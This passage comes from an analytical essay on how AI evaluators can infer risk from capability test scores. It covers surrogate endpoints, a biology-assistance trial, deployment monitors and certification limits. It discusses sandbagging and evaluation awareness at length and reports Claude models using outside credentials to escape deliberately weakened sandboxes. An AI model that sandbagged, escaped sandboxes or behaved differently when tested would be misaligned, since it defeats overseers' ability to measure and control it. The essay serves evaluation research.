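f(x | R) f(y | r) − f(y | R) f(x | r) = Σ [f(x | H) f(y | L) − f(y | H) f(x | L)] × [p(H | R) p(L | r) − p(L | R) p(H | r)]

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of capability levels H > L. The premise about scores makes the first bracket at least zero, and the premise about risk does the same for the second. The left side is therefore at least zero too, which is the MLR of the score in risk.

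In the earlier test example, the prior probabilities that a system is weak, moderate or strong are 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose that 2% of weak systems, 10% of moderate ones and 40% of strong ones would lead to serious harm through misuse if developers released them without safeguards. Because the only outcomes are harm and no harm, the second premise requires only that these percentages never fall as capability rises. The probability of harm from such a release is 12% before the test, 5.6% after a low score, 11.8% after a middling one and 22.3% after a high one.

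A high score is weaker evidence of risk than of capability. It is six times as likely from a strong system as from a weak one, but only 2.1 times as likely from a system that would lead to harm as from one that wouldn't, because both of the latter groups include systems at all three capability levels. The ratio for risk can never exceed the largest ratio between two capability levels.

An evaluator can relax the second premise if her prior is about capability and she knows how risk depends on it. Under the first premise, the posterior for capability after a higher score dominates the posterior after a lower one. The higher score then justifies a higher risk estimate if the distribution of risk at each level of capability dominates the distribution at every lower level. If she cares only about expected harm, she needs only that expected harm never falls as capability rises.

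The chain is harder to establish if several abilities lie between the score and the risk. *Lattice-Based Characterizations and Inference for Multivariate Dependence* (2026) gives a version for this case that requires each link to satisfy an inequality much like affiliation, in addition to conditional independence. As an earlier section showed, a pass/fail task that draws on two abilities can't satisfy such an inequality for both a pass and a fail.

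### Correlations don't chain

It is tempting to replace the premises with two correlations, one between score and capability and one between capability and risk. If these are a and b, the correlation between score and risk can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a = b = 0.6, the third correlation can be anywhere in the range 0.36 ± 0.64, or −0.28 to 1. Two equal correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if they exceed about 0.71.

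The lowest value could arise if some trait raised scores but lowered risk. Let u be a system's willingness to follow its developer's instructions. If θ and u are independent, each with a spread of 1, and

score = 0.6θ + 0.8u and risk = 0.6θ − 0.8u

then score and risk each have a correlation of 0.6 with capability and a correlation of −0.28 with each other. The third premise fails here, because among systems of equal capability, those with higher scores are more obedient and therefore safer.

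The third premise also doesn't guarantee that score and harm are positively correlated when each is positively correlated with capability. Suppose that weak, moderate and strong systems are equally common, that they always score 2, 0 and 4 respectively, and that they cause 0, 4 and 2 units of harm. The third premise holds because the score adds no information about harm once we know the level. Score and harm each have a correlation of 0.5 with the level, but their correlation with each other is −0.5. Such cases can't occur under MLR, because neither sequence can then fall as capability rises. If all three quantities are jointly normal and the third premise holds, the correlation between score and risk is the product of a and b, which is 0.36 when both are 0.6.

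### Harm that peaks in the middle

The second premise is plausible for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can usually do more with a more capable tool. It is less plausible for accidents. A weak agent may be unable to change anything important on a company's servers, a moderate one may be able to delete a database without understanding what depends on it, and a strong one may see the problem and stop. If these systems cause serious accidents 1%, 10% and 3% of the time, the estimates are:

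| Harm and prior (weak, moderate, strong) | After low | After middling | After high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse; 50%, 30%, 20% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 22.3% |
| Accidents; 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Accidents; 5%, 47.5%, 47.5% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The accident figures are invented, but they show how a high score on the same test could become reassuring as models improve. When most new systems are weak, a high score mainly rules out systems too weak to do damage, but when few are weak, it mainly rules out half-competent ones. The misuse estimate rises with the score under either prior, so an evaluator who refers to "risk" without specifying the harm could be right about one kind and wrong about another.

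Safeguards can also make the second premise false if developers protect their most capable systems best. This happens when safeguards reduce the strong systems' chance of harm through misuse from 40% to less than the moderate systems' 10%. An analyst who is sure that a system is either moderate or strong should then treat a higher score as evidence of lower risk. With the 50%, 30% and 20% prior, however, a high score supports a higher risk estimate than a middling score does until the strong systems' chance of harm falls below about 2.5%, a sixteenth of its original value.

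### When a score triggers the safeguards

The third premise can also fail, because developers assign safeguards partly based on scores. If two systems are equally capable, the one with the higher score may be safer because the developer added safeguards in response to that score.

Suppose a developer adds safeguards only after a high score, and the safeguards cut the probability of harm tenfold. The chance of harm through misuse is then 2.2% after a high score and 5.6% after a low score. Most of the remaining risk comes from systems that did not score high. Out of 1,000 systems, about 68 would lead to serious harm, and 62 of those would have had low scores.

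The case for adding the safeguards still stands because it depends on the harm expected without them, and the original estimates of 5.6%, 11.8% and 22.3% still apply to that scenario. But a reader of the published score needs to know whether a risk estimate refers to the system before or after the developer's response.

A score can also carry separate information that points the same way as capability. For instance, a system that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets a low score, and its refusal is some evidence that it would refuse an attacker too. The order of the estimates survives if

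P(harm | θ, s)

never falls as either θ or s rises. Moving to a higher score then raises the risk at each level of capability, or leaves it unchanged, and also shifts probability towards higher levels. The third premise is therefore sufficient but not necessary. An evaluator who doubts it should ask whether, among equally capable systems, the ones with higher scores are likely to be more dangerous or less.

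### What training does to a score and to the risk

A developer who retrains a model to lower its score on a dangerous task wants to know whether the retraining also lowers the risk. Comparing different systems can't settle that, even if systems with higher scores are reliably more dangerous.

Medical researchers face this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for a slower outcome such as survival. In the late 1980s, for example, a large trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors also increased their risk of death. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. A treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome.

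*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) credits Chen, Geng and Jia with showing in 2007 that the usual criteria for a good surrogate don't exclude this. One of those criteria requires the treatment to affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and even that is not enough. VanderWeele later showed that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions, and all of them have plausible counterparts in training:

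- The treatment affects the outcome by another route, in the opposite direction. Training might make a model better at hacking while making it much less willing to help attackers. If its success rate rises from 40% to 60% and the share of harmful requests it accepts falls from 50% to 10%, the share of harmful requests that succeed falls from 20% to 6%.
- Something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Models trained with more computing power may have higher scores and also be more dangerous, so that the two rise together across models even if practising the test changes only the score.
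- The treatment improves the surrogate in cases where that doesn't matter for the outcome. This can happen inside a single benchmark.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose that a hacking test has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, that a model solves half of each, and that only success on the hard tasks enables serious harm. After retraining, the model solves 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. Its score falls from 50% to 32%, although it has become more dangerous. A developer who looked only at the total score would wrongly conclude that retraining had reduced the risk.

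*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even in a randomised trial, because randomising the treatment doesn't randomise the surrogate, and unmeasured factors may still influence both the surrogate and the outcome. It also shows that a positive effect of the surrogate on the outcome excludes the paradox only if the effect exceeds a certain threshold. A developer who retrained a random half of its models could therefore learn how retraining changes scores but not how it affects harm, unless someone also measured an outcome closer to the harm itself.

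### A trial in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this for the fear that language models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The concern arose because, by 2025, leading models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks. But these benchmarks test knowledge and short digital tasks, and laboratory work also takes manual skill and weeks of troubleshooting.

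The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. None of the models had safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results.

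The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This result is weak evidence against the expectation that benchmark scores carry over directly, because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is about 2.6 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, when each hypothesis is given the baseline success rate that fits it best. An analyst who started with even odds between these two hypotheses would still give doubling a 28% probability.

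Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. The best result on a single task was in growing cells, where 69% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without.

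A larger share of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but they didn't complete more workflows. Part of the reason is that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as the others did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

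The trial therefore suggests that the link from benchmark scores to this kind of harm was weak in mid-2025. It doesn't test whether that link is monotone, because it compares access to models with no access, rather than weaker models with stronger ones. The multiplier of 1.4 isn't an estimate of risk either, because expected harm also depends on how many people try, and the trial fixed that number. If models doubled the number of attempts without changing the chance that each one succeeds, the expected number of successes would still double.

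The results may also be a poor guide to current systems. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, and a trained biologist might get much more out of the same model than the trial's novice participants did. An analyst could reasonably use the 1.4 figure as a starting point for older models and expect a larger effect from newer ones, but she would have to judge the size of the increase herself.

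### A scheme for updating risk directly

Some researchers prefer to estimate risk from a system's behaviour after release rather than from test scores. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that tracks a deployed system's inputs and behaviour without access to its internal workings. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among the system's datasets, its hardware and the model. For each source, the monitor keeps a normal distribution over a hidden risk state, updates it after every interaction and converts it into a rating between 0 and 1. The ratings determine whether to intervene, for example by cutting off an unreliable data source.

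The scheme passes through several steps at which a higher value should lead to a higher value at the next. Banerjee and Raju prove only one of these:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| More worrying behaviour raises the estimate of the hidden risk state | Left to the trained monitor |
| A higher estimate, with uncertainty fixed, never lowers the rating | Assumed |
| Higher ratings never mean lower risk for the whole system | Assumed |
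| A higher rating never leads to a weaker intervention | Proved for rules with ordered tiers |

The proved step holds almost by construction. If a rule assigns stronger interventions to higher bands of ratings, a higher rating can't lead to a weaker intervention. Banerjee and Raju point out that it could if the monitor learns its policy freely.

The assumption of fixed uncertainty matters because a higher average estimate of risk can produce a milder response if the uncertainty also grows. In the worked example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines, and the rating is the probability that the hidden state exceeds zero. The estimate for the dataset has a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.25, which gives a rating of 0.977 and triggers the strongest intervention, reserved for ratings above 0.90. If the mean rose to 0.60 and the spread grew to 0.50, the rating would fall to 0.885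 and the rule would choose a weaker intervention.

Banerjee and Raju separate surprise from risk because an unexpected action may be harmless and a harmful one may be routine. They measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave to what happened. In the example, the assistant answers confidently without citing sources, which the monitor had expected with probability 4%. The surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation.

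Banerjee and Raju's results on interventions face the same difficulty that underlies the surrogate paradox. Their proof that an intervention lowers expected risk assumes that the intervention works often enough to outweigh any increase in risk when it fails. They note that good predictions don't establish this assumption, and that it has to be tested for each deployment. They have not yet tried the scheme on a real system, and the numbers in their example are illustrative.

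One of the paper's theorems shows what evidence a real test would need. The probability that true risk exceeds its permitted limit is at most the probability that the rating exceeds its threshold, plus the probability that true risk exceeds its limit while the rating is within its threshold. If these are 2% and 3%, the probability that true risk exceeds its limit is at most 5%. The monitor's records can supply the first figure, but the second requires independent evidence of how much harm systems rated within the threshold go on to cause.

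## Testing the assumptions and updating when they are in doubt

Checking whether a test has an MLR also takes independent evidence, in this case about the capability of the systems that took it. The scores alone can't settle the matter. Suppose 100 systems take a test, 20 of them are capable, and 50 score low, 30 middling and 20 high. These totals could come from either of two tests:

| | Low | Middling | High |
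|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: incapable systems | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Test A: capable systems | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Test A: probability of capability | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| Test B: incapable systems | 42 | 28 | 10 |
| Test B: capable systems | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Test B: probability of capability | 16% | 7% | 50% |

Test A is the first section's basic test, which has an MLR. Test B doesn't have one, because a low score on it is better evidence of capability than a middling one. An analyst who sees only the totals can't tell which test she has, and seeing more totals wouldn't help.

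### Why score frequencies don't reveal sandbagging

The sandbagging rate, q, can be just as hard to recover. If sandbagging systems score exactly as incapable ones do, the frequencies depend only on the share of systems that are capable and trying. That share is 20% in every row of this table, so all three rows predict the same 50, 30 and 20:

| Prior | q | After low | After middling | After high |
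|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 76% | 80% | 90% |

The estimates are in the right order in each row, but a low score could mean a 4% or a 76% chance of capability.

There is an exception when the evaluator knows the basic table exactly and knows that sandbagging systems always score low. The frequencies of the three scores are then enough to find both the prior p and q. The frequency of middling scores is 0.3 × (1 − pq), and that of high scores is 0.1 + 0.5p − 0.6pq. Frequencies of 27% and 14% would imply a prior of 20% and a q of 50%. But an evaluator rarely knows that much about how systems sandbag, and if she sees only passes and fails, she can't find both unknowns from a single frequency.

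The same ambiguity affects published results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

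If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to escape as Mythos 5.1, it could still have produced the 3.1% rate by holding back in 85% of the cases where it would otherwise have escaped. Opus 5.5's result counts against this explanation, because it voiced less suspicion of being tested and had nearly the same rate, 3.3%. But this is only weak evidence of better conduct, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

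### Systems whose capability is already known

To fill in the rows of the table, an evaluator needs systems whose capability she knows independently of the test. One source is training checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developer saves at intervals during training. Later checkpoints have usually learned more. If the test has an MLR, the likelihood ratio of a later checkpoint to an earlier one should never fall as the score rises.

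Checkpoints have drawbacks, though. Later checkpoints have also had more chances to memorise leaked answers and to learn what tests look like, so scores can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the ability. And running one checkpoint 500 times gives a precise distribution for that checkpoint only, while each row of the table covers every system at its level, including those trained quite differently.

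Using models of known relative strength avoids some of this. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports three OpenAI models' results on Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute built to be hard to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 full attempts, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. These results fit the expected order, but they don't show which Astra model is stronger. With so few attempts, either model's true success rate could be below 80%, and the older model's could be higher than the newer one's.

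A technical error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. If the error helped all the models equally, their ranking may still be correct, but passing is weaker evidence of capability than the designers planned.

Results sometimes contradict the expected order. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that scores on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability fell slightly with GPT-6.2, while scores on its tests for Critical capability rose slightly. The drop could be chance, a real loss of skill or, as thezvi worries, deliberate underperformance. The evaluator also has to ask where her expected order came from, because agreement with it is weak support for the test if it came from other benchmarks with the same faults. BSDProbe's rankings have this problem too.

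Stronger elicitation can show that individual scores were too low. Suppose the evaluator retests the 80 systems that scored low or middling, using better tools and more computing power, and finds the ability in 7 of the 50 low scorers and 2 of the 30 middling ones. At least 14% of the low scorers and at least about 7% of the middling ones were then capable, but under an MLR the share should not fall as scores rise. She has to retest both groups because otherwise she has nothing to compare the low scorers' figure with. She also has to assume that the new method works equally well on both groups and that it reveals the ability instead of teaching it, as fine-tuning might.

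Counts this small could easily be due to chance, and a proper check would need many more systems. In the earlier test that had dominance without MLR, among systems that missed the top score, 80% of capable ones and 67% of incapable ones scored low. If the evaluator tests 20 systems of each kind, that 13-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points. The evaluator would need to test nearly 130 of each kind for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

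Few teams could assemble that many systems, so a study that finds no violation usually can't rule out a moderate one. But twenty systems of each kind are enough to support the cruder claim that capable systems score high more often than incapable ones. On the same test, 50% of capable systems and 10% of incapable ones score high, and with twenty of each, that 40-point gap is about three times its standard error.

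Events after a test can also show that its scores were too reassuring. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a simulation of the company's internal coding traffic, which OpenAI can check against what the model later does in real sessions. But real-world use provides evidence mainly about models that developers chose to release, with safeguards in place, and none about models that scored badly and were never released.

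### What a finite set of tests can certify

Even a well-validated test covers only a sample of the tasks that matter. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on such a sample can support a claim about all the tasks. They define a capability as any summary of how a system performs across a whole family of tasks. The evaluator knows the family but sees only the system's results on finitely many tasks and can't inspect the system's internal workings.

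Estimating average performance in many environments can take fewer tests when the environments share tasks. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average in each of 1,000 environments, such as different professions, with an error of at most ε. If the environments have no tasks in common, she has to sample each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to 1,000 / ε². If they overlap, she can draw tasks from one common distribution and reuse each result across environments, weighting it by the task's probability in each environment divided by its probability in the common distribution.

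The cost depends on how uneven these weights are. For each environment, take the average squared distance of the weights from 1. The χ²-radius, V, is the smallest value that the worst environment's figure can have, over all choices of common distribution. For m environments and a permitted chance δ of failure, the number of tests needed is at most proportional to

(1 + V) × ln(m / δ) / ε²

If each environment uses half of a shared pool of equally likely tasks, the weights are all 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. If the 1,000 environments share no tasks, V is 999. Wu and colleagues show that the dependence on V is unavoidable under a further condition on overlap, roughly that no environment concentrates on tasks the evaluator almost never draws.

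This result also helps explain why evaluation awareness is so damaging. If a system can recognise every test, it can behave differently in tests than in real use. For predicting its behaviour, the two then have no tasks in common, so no weighting of the test results can tell us how it will behave in real use.

Claims about the worst case are much harder to certify. Suppose a system takes inputs of 40 binary digits, about 1.1 trillion in all, and either never fails or fails only on one hidden block of 2,001 consecutive inputs. If the block exists, an evaluator who tries 137 million inputs has at least a 75% chance of missing it and seeing no failures, just as she would with a system that never fails. Any estimate she then gives of the number of failing inputs will be wrong by more than 1,000 in one of the two cases.

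Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The result holds even when there are far more tests than parts in the circuit, and they expect similar results for neural networks. Still, 2,001 failures in 1.1 trillion is a rate of about two in a billion, which is too low to matter when estimating average accuracy. Such rare failures matter if a single one would be a catastrophe, or if an attacker can search for the block.

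A small random test can support even a worst-case claim if the evaluator knows enough about the system's structure. In a parity rule, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, and two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a system follows some parity rule, a wrong rule has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test on 20 random inputs. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability state which assumptions about the tasks the claim depends on.

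### Updating with an upper limit on sandbagging

As Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), evaluators can't yet reliably tell systems that hide an ability from systems that lack it, so any upper limit on q is a judgement. An analyst can still work with such a limit. If sandbagging systems always score low on the basic test, each estimate moves in only one direction as q rises, so the extreme estimates come from q = 0 and from q at its limit. From a prior of 20%, they are:

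| Score | q at most 0.2 | q at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4–10% | 4–19% |
| Middling | 17–20% | 11–20% |
| High | 55–60% | 43–60% |

With a limit of 0.2, the ranges don't overlap, so a higher score supports a higher estimate whatever the true rate is. With a limit of 0.5, the ranges for low and middling scores overlap because q could exceed 1/3, above which a low score supports a higher estimate than a middling one. The range for a high score stays well above both.

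The ranges of estimates after two scores can overlap even when it is clear which score gives the higher estimate. If the prior is also uncertain, anywhere from 10% to 30%, and the limit on q stays at 0.2, the range is 2–17% after a low score and 8–30% after a middling one. But for any particular prior and any q up to 0.2, the middling score gives the higher estimate. An analyst should therefore compare two scores under the same assumptions before deciding that their order is unknown.

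### Pass marks and averages

The evaluator can also discard the distinction that sandbagging threatens. If she counts only a high score as a pass, then with q at most 0.5 the estimate is 43–60% after a pass and 10–16% after a fail. If she also counts a middling score as a pass, the estimate is 22–36% after a pass and 4–19% after a fail. With either pass mark, the estimate is higher after a pass than after a fail, as dominance alone would guarantee. But the higher mark is more robust, because a pass remains better evidence of capability than a fail until q reaches 5/6, compared with 5/9 for the lower mark.

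However, she can no longer distinguish low scores from middling ones, which would have been worth doing if q were small. A mark that works for one pair of levels may also be useless for another, so it makes sense that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability.

An analyst who can put probabilities on rival models of the test can average over them. Suppose she gives 70% to a model in which q is 0 and 30% to one in which it is 0.5. For a single score from one system, this is equivalent to a q of 0.15, and her estimates are 9%, 18% and 56%. Averaging the two models' posteriors with weights of 70% and 30% would give 8.4% after a low score instead of the correct 8.9%, because a low score is some evidence for the higher q.

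Averaging produces a single number that is convenient for decisions, but the number depends on weights chosen by judgement. Different weights can reverse which scores raise more concern. An analyst who gave equal weight to q = 0 and q = 0.8 would get an average of 0.4, and a low score would then raise more concern than a middling one. Publishing a range alongside the average lets readers see how much the result depends on the weights.

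### Whether wide ranges paralyse decisions

A developer might object that ranges are useless to someone who has to decide whether to release a model. An estimate of 4–19% could support either releasing the model or delaying it, and a cautious committee can always widen the range until no model seems safe.

Often, though, the range doesn't affect the decision. A developer who takes precautions when the probability of capability exceeds 30% will take them only after a high score, for every q up to 0.5. If her threshold is 15%, the ranges for low and middling scores both include it, but she can calculate how low q must be to settle the decision. After a low score, she would have to show that q is below about 0.36 to be sure that the estimate is under 15%. After a middling score, showing that q is below about 0.29 would ensure that the estimate is above 15%.

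She can also work out how much another test would narrow the range. For example, she could retest low scorers with elicitation that brings out the ability in 80% of sandbagging systems and never in incapable ones. If the retest doesn't reveal the ability, the range of 4–19% shrinks to about 4–6%. A second benchmark on which the system could sandbag just as easily might hardly narrow it.

That is a good reply to the objection if a useful test exists. The 80% figure would also need evidence, which would currently be hard to get. Where no practical test narrows the range, the developer has to decide which mistake would be worse and act on the end of the range that guards against it.

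### Reading a biology result from Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system card *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows how many of these assumptions one result can depend on. It presents two versions of one model, Fable with stricter safeguards and Mythos with looser ones. Anthropic judged that the model does not reach CB-2, its threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A model at that level could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits such work.

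Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's results. No report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

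Inferring "below CB-2" from a feasibility score of 3 assumes that a model at CB-2 would probably have led to higher scores. Nobody has a model known to be at that level, so this row of the table is guesswork. Reports written by leading experts in the same time, without a model, would partly substitute for such a model. If their reports also scored 3, the low score would be little evidence about the model being tested.

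The score must also reflect what the model can do. According to the card, teams had significant operational problems, which were not necessarily due to the model's capability but to particular products and tools. Suppose a model below CB-2 has a 95% chance of scoring 3 or less, while a model at CB-2 has a 10% chance with good tools and a 50% chance with bad ones. From a prior of 20%, that result lowers the probability of CB-2 to 2.6% with good tools but only to 12% with bad ones.

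Another assumption is that the model did not hold back. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. If a model at CB-2 also sandbagged 20% of the time, the 12% would become 14%. With these invented figures, the bad tools are a bigger problem than the sandbagging, and they are probably easier to fix.

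The two measures may also reflect different abilities. The number of working days rose by nearly 80% while feasibility stayed low. According to the card, the model is strong at literature review and computational analysis, which could account for the time saved, but it misjudges how novel and important its ideas are. Feasibility is the more relevant measure if replacing a rare expert requires that judgement, but the time saved matters more if an expert user can supply it.

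Ranking models doesn't determine where the threshold lies. thezvi agrees that this model has probably not reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Anthropic has relied partly on comparisons between models. In July, it noted that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. In September, it placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

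Such a comparison with the previous model is reasonable for one step if overall capability tracks the dangerous skill. But modest increases add up over a series of models. Six successive increases of 20% in the number of working days would roughly triple it. A cut-off fixed before testing would catch that, while a comparison with the previous model might not.
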